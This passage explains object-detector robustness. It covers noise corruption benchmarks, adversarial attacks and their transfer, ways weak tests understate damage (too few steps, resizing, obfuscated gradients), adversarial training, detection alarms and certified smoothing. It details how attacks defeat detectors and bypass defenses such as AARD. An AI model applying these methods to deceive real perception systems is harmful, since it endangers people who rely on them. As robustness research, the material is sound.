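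COCO-C also includes shot noise, whose PSNR is within 0.8 dB of Gaussian noise's at every severity. OWL-ViT's mAP never differs by more than 0.9 points between the two. YOLO-World's mAP differs by up to about 5 points. It scores 23.4 under Gaussian noise and 18.2 under shot noise at severity 2, and 8.5 and 4.7 at severity 4.

The benchmark departs further from reality by adding noise at the wrong stage. Real noise enters at the sensor, before the camera reconstructs colors from neighboring pixels, removes some of the noise and compresses the image. These steps leave noise that is blotchy and correlated between neighboring pixels. The benchmark instead adds independent noise to every pixel value of the finished photograph.

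Severity 5 may also be stronger than the noise most cameras produce, even faulty ones. Becker and colleagues measured simulated damage to two common types of image sensor, CCD and CMOS. At the highest damage level, the PSNR was 16.0 dB for CCD, about the same as Gaussian noise at severity 3, and 14.3 dB for CMOS, between severities 3 and 4.

Michaelis and colleagues argue that robustness to their synthetic corruptions goes together with robustness to natural ones. A Faster R-CNN trained on daytime driving scenes had an mAP of 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Adding stylized images to its training data, which also raised mPC on all three benchmarks, raised the night mAP to 22.5. This gain is consistent with their claim, but it is small, and night scenes differ from daytime ones in lighting and contrast as well as noise, so the result is weak evidence that a Gaussian noise score predicts how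 a detector will perform with a noisy camera.

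## How do adversarial perturbations degrade detectors, and when does a test understate them?

An adversarial perturbation can remove nearly all of a detector's accuracy. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attacked an ordinarily trained Faster R-CNN on COCO with an L∞ budget of ε = 4 out of 255, and its mAP50 fell from 62.2 to 0.1. Many papers report much smaller drops. Some detectors do resist better, but a drop can also be small because the testers computed the perturbation on a different model, resized the image afterwards or stopped the search too early.

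### Which part of the loss an attack pushes on

The loss has three parts, for class, box position and objectness. An attack on the objectness part can make the detector miss objects or report ones that aren't there. An attack on the class part shifts probability from the right class to others and can change the label, and an attack on the position part moves or resizes the box.

An attack on one part of a detector's output does not always cause the matching type of error. Suppose a detector with a softmax gives a car a score of 0.90, and an attack on the class part lowers this to 0.05, with the rest spread over "truck" (0.40), "bus" (0.30) and background (0.25). At a threshold of 0.25 the detector reports a truck (a class flip), but at 0.5 it reports nothing (a miss). Nguyen and colleagues note that attacks on detectors without an objectness output make objects vanish in this way, by lowering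 the class score or raising the background score.

Li and colleagues found the same tendency when they attacked only the class loss of three detectors. According to COCO's analysis tool, the attack mainly caused missed objects and false boxes on background, although each error type's share depends on the order in which the tool corrects the errors.

An attack can cause several kinds of error in one image. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, attacked the class loss of SSD, an early single-stage detector, with increasing perturbation budgets (ε). At ε = 2, one box stayed roughly in place but its label changed to "dining table", the boxes for a horse and a person vanished, and SSD detected a chair where there was none. At ε = 8, it also reported a potted plant.

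### Class and position share one network

SSD predicts classes and box positions in separate branches that use features from the same underlying network. Zhang and Wang tested whether an attack on one task damages the other. They took a single gradient step with ε = 8 to raise either the class loss or the position loss. Each attack lowered both classification accuracy and mean IoU on candidate boxes that started out close to an object.

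They attribute this to the network the two tasks share, where a weakness affects both, and to NMS, which uses scores and positions together. They took these measurements before NMS, so of the two, only the shared network can explain them.

On Pascal VOC, attacking the class loss alone cut SSD's mAP50 from 72.1 to 1.5, and attacking the position loss alone cut it to 0.0. An mAP near zero therefore does not show which loss the attacker used.

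The gradients of the class and position losses partly conflict, so attacking both together may not be best. Suppose that raising a pixel value by one step increases the class loss by 0.6 and lowers the position loss by 0.2. An attack on the sum raises the pixel value because the total grows by 0.4, but this also slightly improves the box. At another pixel, the attack may increase the position loss and lower the class loss.

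This matters for adversarial training, which trains a detector on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. Zhang and Wang trained SSD on images from different attacks. They tested the results against attacks on each loss and against Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an early attack that lowers the score of the correct class and raises that of a wrong one. The table gives mAP50 on Pascal VOC, with ε = 8:

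| Training images attack | Clean | Attack on class loss | Attack on position loss | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (ordinary training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| class loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| position loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| both losses together | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| one loss, whichever attack raises the total more | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Training against both losses together gave the lowest clean score and the weakest defense against the class attack. Zhang and Wang attribute this to conflict between the two losses' gradients. Their method, in the last row, computes one attack per loss for each image and trains on the one that raises the total loss more.

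The same conflict can make a test too mild. Li and colleagues attacked adversarially trained detectors on COCO with ε = 4. Faster R-CNN's mAP50 was 25.5 under an attack on the class loss, 29.3 under an attack on both losses and 40.5 under an attack on the position loss. FCOS, a single-stage detector without predefined box shapes, scored lowest under the combined attack (24.0, against 25.2 for the class loss). Attacking only the position loss would have made both detectors look far more robust than they were. Running all three attacks and reporting the lowest score avoids having to guess which attack is strongest.

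### What the named attacks are for

DAG is designed to change the predicted class. TOG is a family of attacks that follow the gradient of the detector's loss, with separate versions for making objects vanish, adding false detections, changing labels and causing any kind of error. EBAD targets a label chosen by the attacker and adjusts the weight given to each source model based on the loss of one other model, the "victim".

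OSFD, which targets no particular error, weakens the internal features that matter most for detecting an object and strengthens those around them. PhantomSponges makes the detector predict nonexistent objects to overload NMS and slow detection. If the detector still found every car but too late to brake, the attack would have succeeded, yet mAP would drop only slightly because it doesn't measure speed.

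### Attacks computed on another model

Winter and colleagues ran EBAD and OSFD against seven detectors trained on COCO, using Pascal VOC test images. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP each detector lost at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For OSFD, the column gives the model used to compute the perturbation, and "direct" marks a detector attacked with its own gradients.

| Detector | Clean mAP | EBAD, ε = 30 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
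|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 74.5 (direct) | 91.3 (direct) | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 72.5 (direct) | 90.7 | 95.7 (direct) | 89.8 |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 (direct) |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | 89.6 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

OSFD perturbations computed on YOLOv3 reduced the mAP of every detector by more than 84%, except for DINO, a later relative of DETR. EBAD worked well against the two models used to compute its perturbations but lost most of its effect on YOLOX, Mask R-CNN and DINO.

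Winter and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. DETR, which is transformer-based, lost about 90% of its mAP to OSFD. Mask R-CNN with a Swin-T transformer backbone lost 85.5% to a perturbation from YOLOv3, whose backbone is convolutional. Only DINO held up against OSFD, but it also has the largest Swin backbone tested and the highest clean score, and the benchmark included no direct attack on it.

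The OSFD perturbation that hurt DINO most was made using Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a smaller relative of DINO's. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that, among their adversarially trained detectors, perturbations transferred more easily between detectors that shared a backbone but had different detection parts than between detectors with different backbones. But perturbations don't always transfer well, even when the backbone is the same. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on 500 COCO images, FCOS and DETR lost less than 10% of their mAP to EBAD perturbations from other detectors with their ResNet-50 backbone.

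A detector can also resist transferred perturbations and still be easy to attack directly. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a YOLOv3 with the small MobileNet backbone lost an average of 4.4% of its mAP to EBAD perturbations computed on six other detectors, the smallest loss of the seven models. It lost 43.4%, the largest loss, to perturbations computed on the model itself.

DETR lost only 8.0% in that study even when EBAD attacked it directly, but this is likely because EBAD is a weak attack on this type of detector. When Zhou and colleagues attacked Deformable DETR directly with NumbOD, its mAP50 on COCO fell from 60.8 to 1.7. The two tests used different attacks and slightly different detectors, so they are not directly comparable, but the NumbOD result is also a reason to doubt that DINO would withstand a direct attack.

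The gap between direct and transferred attacks remains after adversarial training. Zhang and Wang's best SSD scored 28.5 under a direct DAG attack. Under DAG perturbations generated on five other detectors, it scored between 49.1 and 49.5, slightly above its clean score of 48.0. A tester with only the transfer results would have concluded that DAG does not lower the detector's score.

Using more source models makes a transfer test harder to pass. Nguyen and colleagues found that EBAD perturbations built from four models with different designs degraded every unseen detector more than perturbations built from two did.

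### A different copy, a different size

Two models with the same name may have different weights. Winter and colleagues computed TOG perturbations on the YOLOv3 that comes with TOG's code, and the model's mAP fell from 78.7 to 1.9. On the YOLOv3 from MMDetection, a widely used library of detectors, the attack lowered mAP only from 75.8 to 59.5. The version of TOG that makes objects vanish lowered mAP to 17.2 on the first copy and 66.9 on the second.

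MMDetection's YOLOv3 is not robust to TOG, though. When Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the attack to run directly on this model, it lost about 60% of its mAP on COCO with ten gradient steps. The score of 59.5 is therefore a transfer result, showing that a perturbation fitted to one copy's weights worked poorly on the other.

Resizing can have a similar effect. Winter and colleagues ran AFOG, a recent attack designed for transformer-based detectors, against DETR with a measured L∞ change of 30. DETR's mAP was 13.2 when the attacked images were kept at the size AFOG used to compute them. Resizing the same images back to their original dimensions raised mAP to 66.6, compared with 80.3 on clean images.

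Resizing blurs any very fine patterns in a perturbation. If an attack raises one pixel value by 8 and lowers its neighbor by 8, averaging the two cancels the change completely. Random noise of the same strength would only partly cancel, so resizing weakens a perturbation made of fine alternating patterns more than it weakens noise.

AFOG's score of 13.2 applies to an attacker who can change the exact pixels that enter the network. An attacker who submits an ordinary image file, which the system then resizes, gets something closer to 66.6 if the attack ignores the resizing. An attacker who knows about the resizing can include it in the computation. Zhang and Wang did this when they used a YOLO detector with 416-pixel inputs to compute perturbations for an SSD with 300-pixel inputs, putting a differentiable resizing step in front of YOLO. The score of 66.6 therefore measures how fragile one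 perturbation is, and DETR could do much worse against an attack that accounts for resizing.

Winter and colleagues left the TOG and AFOG attacks out of their main comparison because they wanted attacks that transfer. That choice suits a benchmark of practical attacks, but the results give little evidence of how detectors hold up against a direct attack with the strongest available method.

### Too few steps, or steps that are too large

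An attack that runs for too few steps understates the damage its perturbation budget allows. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues with ε = 10, one TOG step lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP50 on COCO from 58.1 to 48.3, and ten steps lowered it to 25.8. Even ten steps were probably far too few. Li and colleagues used 20 steps with ε = 4 and lowered their Faster R-CNN's score to 0.1. Any perturbation that fits a budget of 4 also fits a budget of 10, so the worst attack at ε = 10 does at least as much damage as the worst at ε = 4. The two models were trained differently and the attacks used different losses, but the gap is too wide for 25.8 to be the lowest score possible at ε = 10.

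EBAD shows a similar gap between papers. Nguyen and colleagues allowed ten queries to the detector and found that EBAD with ε = 10 reduced YOLOv3's mAP by 22%. Winter and colleagues' benchmark used the same ε but otherwise kept the attack's default settings, and YOLOv3's mAP fell from 75.8 to 22.0, a loss of 71%. The two studies used different datasets, which accounts for some of the difference, but the query limit probably matters too.

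Nguyen and colleagues limited attacks to ten steps because some attacks query the detector thousands of times, which a deployed system could notice. That reasoning applies to an attacker who has to send images to someone else's system, but not to one who has a copy of the weights and can run as many steps as needed undetected. A ten-step test therefore measures the risk from the first attacker but understates the risk from the second.

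More attack steps do not always reduce mAP further. EBAD reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 24.3% with one query and by 22.4% with ten. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average change per pixel value fell from the maximum of 10 to about 5 over the iterations. The search targets classification accuracy rather than mAP, so later steps can undo some of the damage to mAP.

Step size also matters. According to Li and colleagues, earlier tests of detector defenses used PGD with a step as large as the whole budget. With ε = 8 and a step of 8, starting from the clean image, each pixel value can only be 8 lower, unchanged or 8 higher, because the projection cuts off any change beyond the budget. With a step of 2, the change can take nine values from −8 to +8, so the search can find perturbations that the coarser one misses. Li and colleagues tried four step sizes, from a tenth of the budget to the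 full budget, and a quarter of the budget did the most damage.

### Defenses that only stop the usual attack

One defense, AARD, worked at one attack step size and failed at another. AARD adds a component that classifies images as clean or adversarial, and trains the detector to process the two kinds differently. Its original paper reported an mAP50 of 41.5 on Pascal VOC under an attack on the class loss with ε = 8. Li and colleagues ran the released code and weights with the same budget and changed only the step size. The score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD.

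They found that AARD's judging component reacted only to large changes and that several small steps got past it. AARD scored 75.4 on clean images, almost as high as the undefended detector's 76.2, while the other defenses compared scored about 55. It gave almost no protection, though a defense that keeps the clean score high is not necessarily ineffective.

A proper test of a defense adapts the attack to it. Li and colleagues call their attacks adaptive because the attacks compute the gradient of the final loss through the entire detector, including any added parts. An attack that ignores those parts may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

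A defense can also hide the gradient. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters the detector. Tiny changes to a pixel then usually don't change the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The detector behind the rounding step is as vulnerable as before, and an attacker can get a usable gradient again by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in their work on image classifiers and warned that it gives a false sense of security.

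Simple checks can expose a weak test without any new attack. Increasing the perturbation budget should never raise the detector's score, and a large enough budget should bring it close to zero. An attack with direct access to the detector should lower the score at least as much as one transferred from another model. The detector should never score higher under attack than on clean images, because leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget. If a result fails any of these checks, the search missed stronger perturbations.

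### Equal ε, unequal change

Papers often compare attacks at similar values of ε, but those attacks may not be equally visible. Winter and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how much each attack changed the images. LPIPS compares an image-classification network's internal responses to the original and altered images, and it matches human judgments of similarity better than simple pixel differences do.

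OSFD had the smallest L∞ norm in the benchmark, 7, but its LPIPS was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD with ε = 10. By LPIPS, OSFD altered the picture nearly twice as much, even though its maximum change was smaller. The L∞ norm is the same whether a perturbation changes one value by 7 or every value by 7. On a 640 × 640 RGB image, the L2 norms of those two perturbations are 7 and about 7,760. In the benchmark, L2 followed LPIPS more closely than L∞ did.

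In the images they examined, Winter and colleagues could hardly see perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2, while those above 0.3 left visible traces. They say this observation needs a proper study. LPIPS can also vary widely between images attacked with the same setting. CAA with ε = 30 had a mean LPIPS of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the changes were barely visible in some images and obvious in others.

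OSFD resizes images, and Winter and colleagues measured L∞ at the attack's own resolution but resized the images back before computing LPIPS, so the resizing may account for part of the 0.19. LPIPS might also rate OSFD as more visible than people would, because OSFD works by distorting features inside a network and LPIPS measures distortion of such features. However, Winter and colleagues also looked at the images and judged the L∞ ranking to be visually wrong.

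In a comparison of detectors, "robust at ε = 8" means little without the norm, the resolution and a measure of visible change. A 90% drop from a perturbation that a person can plainly see is a different finding from the same drop at an LPIPS of 0.1.

### What adversarial training achieves

Li and colleagues built the strongest detectors in their comparison by starting from a backbone trained on adversarial images for ImageNet classification, then training the whole detector on adversarial images for detection. Earlier defenses had used backbones trained on clean images. For Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, with ε = 8, switching to the adversarially trained backbone raised mAP50 from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images and from 19.0 to 32.2 under the class attack.

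The choice of backbone also mattered more than the type of detector. With the same ResNet-50 backbone, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR (a relative of DETR) scored between 25.2 and 27.7 under the class attack on COCO. A newer backbone, ConvNeXt-T, raised all three to about 32. Li and colleagues then made that backbone deeper and the rest of each detector smaller, and got these mAP50 scores on COCO with ε = 4:

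| Detector | Clean | Attack on class loss | Attack on position loss | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 56.5 | 33.3 | 47.3 | 37.1 |
| FCOS | 55.0 | 33.3 | 52.2 | 31.9 |
| DN-DETR | 53.0 | 32.8 | 47.8 | 31.7 |

Faster R-CNN is the best detector when ranked by the lowest attacked score in each row, which for it is 33.3. It keeps 59% of its clean score under attack, but the tradeoff is a clean score about 6 points below that of an ordinarily trained Faster R-CNN (62.2).

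Small objects fare worse under attack. Under the class attack, this Faster R-CNN's mAP50-95 fell from 47.5 to 30.0 for large objects (63% retained) and from 19.6 to 7.8 for small ones (40% retained). Nguyen and colleagues also found larger drops for small objects under transferred EBAD perturbations. Some of this may come from IoU, because the same pixel error lowers it more for small boxes.

The scores in the table are upper limits on the detectors' robustness, since a stronger search might find worse perturbations. Li and colleagues used 20 steps and three losses. They did not run AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing classifiers, because it is slow on detectors and some of its parts only make sense for classification.

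Winter and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores for their own adversarial training, which fine-tunes a detector on images from published attacks. Their best YOLOv3 was trained on three quarters OSFD images and one quarter EBAD images with ε = 50. On Pascal VOC it scored 73.0 on clean images, 68.9 under OSFD (6.6 before the training) and 64.8 under EBAD with ε = 50 (18.1 before). Training on one attack gave less protection against the other, as a YOLOv3 trained only on OSFD scored 53.5 under that EBAD attack, and one trained only on EBAD scored 49.4 under OSFD.

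These results do not show that the YOLOv3 is twice as robust as the detectors of Li and colleagues. The YOLOv3 scored 73.7 under CAA and 73.5 under EBAD, both with ε = 10, which is higher than its clean score of 73.0. One possible reason is that it had trained only on attacked images and had become slightly better at those than at clean ones. Even so, an attack that found the worst perturbation within its budget would not have raised the score.

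Fine-tuning YOLOv3 on ordinary Pascal VOC images, with no defense, raised its mAP under EBAD with ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the better match between the training and test images. The perturbations may also have fitted the old weights and become less effective once the weights changed, as TOG's did on the second copy of YOLOv3. If the test images were generated with the detector before fine-tuning, the reported scores are transfer results. Computing new perturbations from each retrained detector's own gradients would settle the question.

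Certified defenses avoid the problem of weak attacks because they include a proof that no perturbation within a stated size limit can change the result by more than a known amount. Li and colleagues point out that for object detectors, such proofs have so far covered only very small perturbations.

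## Does surviving Gaussian noise mean surviving an adversarial perturbation?

No, a detector can maintain its performance under Gaussian noise and still lose nearly all of it under an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, tested a Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC with both kinds of disturbance. They define strength as the root mean square change per pixel value, so noise and attacks of equal strength have about the same L2 norm.

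Noise up to a strength of 2 out of 255 left mAP50-95 unchanged, while four versions of the TOG attack lowered it substantially by that strength. At a strength of 4, the attacks brought it close to zero, and the noise was only beginning to have an effect. The comparison slightly favors the detector under attack, because TOG keeps each change within the stated strength, so its root mean square change cannot exceed that strength.

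### Why direction matters more than size

A simplified detector shows where this gap comes from. Suppose the raw score of one candidate box is linear, which means that the detector multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of d pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. For a given L2 norm of δ, the score falls most when δ points opposite to w, and it then falls by ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖.

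Gaussian noise changes the score by w·n, a sum of d independent random terms. This sum has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖, so a typical draw moves the score by about that much. The L2 norm of the noise is about σ√d, and an attack with the same norm can move the score by σ√d‖w‖, which is √d times as much.

A 640 × 640 color image has d = 1,228,800 values, so the factor √d is about 1,100. Suppose a car has a raw score of 2.0, which a sigmoid turns into a confidence of 0.88. If noise typically moves the raw score by 0.005, the confidence changes by only about 0.0005. The worst perturbation of the same norm lowers the raw score by about 5.5, to −3.5, and the confidence falls to 0.03.

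Gaussian noise has a large norm, but it is spread evenly over more than a million directions, and only one of them affects this score. The adversarial perturbation lies entirely along that direction.

Most attacks on detectors use an L∞ budget, for which the best perturbation changes every value by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score. If the weights are roughly normally distributed, this perturbation moves the score about 0.8√d times as much as noise with σ = ε, or about 880 times for the same image. The factor is much smaller if only a few pixels have weight, because changing the others does not affect the score.

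### Curved boundaries and real networks

Neural networks are not linear, so the argument needs a version for curved decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the set of images at which the output switches, for example from "car" to "truck". Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how far an image has to move in a random direction before a classifier changes its label. For linear classifiers, they proved that this distance is, with high probability, within a constant factor of √d times the distance to the nearest point of the boundary.

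They proved a similar result for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is very small. To cross a boundary at distance D, random noise typically has to travel about √d × D, almost all of it sideways. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by roughly dD²/2R, which is small compared with D only if R is much larger than d × D. For noise along a single random direction, the theorem requires R to be at least 5d times D, which is more than six million times D for the 640 × 640 image.

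Fawzi and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the behavior of several deep image classifiers, which suggests that the boundaries near ordinary images are fairly flat, even though deep networks probably don't meet that condition everywhere. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of noise, including correlated Gaussian noise, and also reports accurate predictions for deep networks. Both papers study classifiers, so the √d factor is a plausible but untested guide for detectors.

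The 2016 paper also covers perturbations that are mostly random. If an attacker can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions, the perturbation has to be about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one that works in the full d-dimensional space. When m is 1% of d, that factor is 10, compared with about 1,100 for pure noise.

Under the linear approximation, noise raises a score as often as it lowers it. A tester can check this by averaging one box's raw score over many noise draws. If the average differs clearly from the clean-image score, the score is not close to linear at that σ. This probably happens at the stronger severity levels, where clipping also removes contrast. The factor of 1,100 therefore does not measure how much stronger than an attack the noise must be to ruin a detector's mAP. At severity 5, where σ is about 97 out of 255, YOLO-World kept about 5% of its clean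 mAP, while Li and colleagues needed an ε of 4 to bring a Faster R-CNN close to zero. The ratio between those two strengths is about 24, though the detectors and tests differ.

### From noise errors to the nearest attack

A model's errors under noise also help show how vulnerable it is to attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue from theory and experiments on image classifiers that noise errors and adversarial examples are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. If a model makes errors under noise, there is a decision boundary near the original input, and an attack only has to find a small perturbation that crosses it.

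For a flat boundary, the error rate gives the distance exactly. Noise with standard deviation σ moves an image towards the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ. If the boundary lies at distance D, the noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

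D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale and an error rate of 1%, D is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise has an L2 norm of about 111. It leaves the output unchanged in 99 draws out of 100, but a perturbation 1/480 as long would change the output every time.

| Error rate under noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the boundary (L2) | Root mean square change per value, in steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
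| 10% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 0.11 |

An image file cannot store changes of a twentieth of a step, but an attacker can get the same effect with fewer, larger changes. If the weights are roughly normally distributed, changing the 2% of values with the largest weights by one step each is enough to cross a boundary at 0.23.

The table also shows that a good noise score guarantees little. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the boundary. If a detector never fails in 3,000 noise draws on an image, its error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which puts the boundary at least 0.31 away. An L∞ budget of 8 out of 255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 35. To withstand that budget, a linear score with normally distributed weights would need a boundary about 28 away, or 280 standard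 deviations of the noise, which no feasible number of draws could confirm.

Robustness to Gaussian noise and robustness to adversarial perturbation can differ greatly even if, as Ford and colleagues argue, they should improve together. Both depend on the distance to the decision boundary, but a noise test can only measure distances of a few σ.

### More than one box per object

Detectors usually predict several overlapping boxes for an object, which protects them much better from noise than from attacks. Suppose 20 candidate boxes sit on a car, each with its own linear score and a boundary at distance 0.23. The detector misses the car only if all 20 scores fall below the confidence threshold.

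If the 20 weight lists are orthogonal, noise with σ = 0.1 pushes each score below the threshold independently in 1% of draws, and all 20 at once with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. An attack can add the 20 separate perturbations together. Because these are also orthogonal, the norm grows only by a factor of √20, from 0.23 to about 1.04. The noise test would practically never record a miss, yet the attack's perturbation would be less than a hundredth as long as the noise.

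Real candidate boxes on the same car share most of their features, so their scores tend to fall together. As a result, noise causes more misses than in this example, and the attack needs a smaller perturbation.

The reverse is true of false detections. The detector scores thousands of background candidates, and noise creates a false box if it raises any one of them above the confidence threshold.

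### Do robust detectors resist both?

If noise and attacks probe the same boundary, detectors that do well on one test might do well on the other. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) looked for this relationship across 61 detectors. It attacked COCO-trained detectors with PGD and BIM (PGD without the random starting point), using 20 steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255. It also tested them on 25 corruptions at severity 3 and scored each detector by its worst mAP across 23 of these, leaving out two kinds of video compression.

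The paper finds no correlation between detectors' scores under attack and their scores under corruption, but it warns that the corruption scores are so low that they hardly allow any conclusion. Almost every detector failed under simulated motion blur and under fog computed from scene depth, so the worst-case scores are all close to zero and differ too little to show a correlation.

The worst-case score also doesn't measure robustness to Gaussian noise specifically, because a detector's worst corruption was probably blur or fog. Answering the question directly would require plotting each detector's mAP under Gaussian noise against its mAP under attack. The benchmark includes both tests, so this needs no new experiments.

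Clean accuracy complicates any such plot. In the benchmark, detectors with higher clean mAP also scored higher on corrupted images, and for most detectors the same held under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. Under the 20-step attacks, scores were at best weakly related to clean mAP. A study that uses only a weak attack could therefore find a correlation between noise robustness and attack robustness only because both rise with clean mAP. Comparing the share of clean mAP that each detector keeps would reduce this problem, although relative scores can favor detectors with low clean mAP.

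Missing data may also hide a relationship. The benchmark does not include attacks on Co-DETR, one of the two detectors with the best combination of clean and corruption scores, because of limited computing power. The attacks are also generic, so some detectors may look robust only because PGD works poorly against them, as the paper notes.

In one result, the two kinds of robustness differed. The detector TOOD handled corruptions rather well, but its resistance to attack depended on its backbone. That resistance was relatively high with a Swin transformer and among the lowest in the benchmark with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

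For semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, the same L∞ budget made almost all models fail completely. L2 attacks left enough variation to compare models, and robustness to these attacks correlated positively but not strongly with robustness to corruptions in the benchmark. Detectors might show the same correlation under a milder attack.

### An alarm that does not react to noise

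In the Hadamard study, Görnhardt and colleagues also tried to recognize disturbed images from the detector's output. A standard detector has one output per class. They instead assigned each class a binary code, chosen so that any two codes differ in half their digits, and trained the detector to predict the digits. Because the codes have spare digits, the predictions can contradict each other. A small network, trained only on clean images, estimates how much contradiction to expect at a given confidence, and an unusual amount triggers an alarm.

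On Pascal VOC, this alarm separated images under TOG's untargeted attack from clean ones with an AUROC of 93.9%, pooled over all strengths. For Gaussian noise, the AUROC was 50.2%, no better than guessing. It was 51.1% at the strongest noise tested, 16 out of 255, even though noise began to lower mAP at 4.

At low strengths, an alarm has little to react to because the noise does no damage. That explanation no longer works at 16. Noise of this size isn't inherently hard to recognize either, since the component that Becker and colleagues trained to spot degraded images separated Gaussian noise at severity 1 (σ of about 20) almost perfectly. A more likely reason is that noise lowers the scores without making the predicted digits contradict each other more than usual, while the attacks do both.

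An older method, feature squeezing, compares the detector's output on an image with its output on simplified copies. In the same test it reached 34.6% for Gaussian noise, so it usually rated noisy images as less suspicious than clean ones. It is still useful against attacks, so testing it only on noise or only on attacks would give the wrong idea of how well it detects the other.

The alarm performed worse in other tests. Its AUROC was 72.6% for the untargeted attack on COCO and 70.6% for the attack that makes objects vanish on Pascal VOC. For the vanishing attack, it detected only 1.7% of the attacked images when the threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms.

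### Noise on top of an attack

Random noise might be expected to break up a carefully computed pattern. McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020), in *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, tested this on YOLOv3 with an adversarial patch, a 100 × 100 pixel square optimized to stop the detector from finding people. They then added Gaussian noise with σ = 10 out of 255, or a slight blur, to the whole picture. The table gives the mean confidence for "person":

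| Image | 32 images used to compute the patch | 3 test images |
|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 0.904 | 0.978 |
| with noise | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| with patch | 0.189 | 0.297 |
| with patch and noise | 0.187 | 0.153 |
| with patch and blur | 0.817 | 0.937 |

Gaussian noise made almost no difference to the results on clean or attacked images. Varying σ from 1 to 100 changed the mean confidence on attacked images by less than 0.066. On the three test images, noise seemed to help the attack, but with so few images, one extra missed person can produce that effect.

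The linear score explains why noise has so little effect here. With attack and noise together, the score is w·x + w·δ + w·n. The attack's contribution, w·δ, stays the same whatever the noise is, and w·n is small. Blur, like resizing, changes δ by weakening its fine patterns. McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser planned to include blur in the optimization next, to see whether a patch could withstand it.

The images behind each mean probably split into two groups. YOLOv3 returned no box when its confidence was below 0.3, and the paper's examples list such images with a confidence of 0. A mean of 0.189 may therefore come from detecting about a fifth of the people with high confidence and missing the rest.

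### Using noise to prove a bound

Noise cannot test for the worst case, but it can be part of a proof about it. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image. For each box coordinate, such as the left edge of the car's box, the method reports the median across the copies instead of the value from the original image.

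The median has a guaranteed range. For any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε, the smoothed left edge stays between two percentiles of the values collected on the unperturbed image:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

| ε/σ | Guaranteed range for the median |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31st to 69th percentile |
| 1 | 16th to 84th percentile |
| 2 | 2.3rd to 97.7th percentile |

The proof uses a bound on how much a shift can change the probability of an event under Gaussian noise. Suppose that in 84% of the noisy copies the left edge lies at or below pixel 210. Adding a perturbation of length σ to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies by σ. In the worst case, the event "at or below 210" has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its probability falls from 84% to 50%. A curved boundary can only make the fall smaller, so the median left edge is still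 at most 210.

That worst case is the flat boundary from the linear example, so the earlier formula becomes a guarantee. If a smoothed detector decides whether a car is present by majority vote over noisy copies of the image, and the underlying detector is wrong on a share μ of them, no perturbation shorter than −σΦ⁻¹(μ) can reverse the vote. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, and the original may still fail under a much smaller perturbation.

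Chiang and colleagues use the median of the coordinates rather than the mean because a few noisy copies with a box edge on the far side of the image can shift the mean a long way, while the median doesn't depend on how far off those outliers are. The detector may also find a different number of boxes in each copy, so the program has to sort and group the boxes to match their edges before taking the median.

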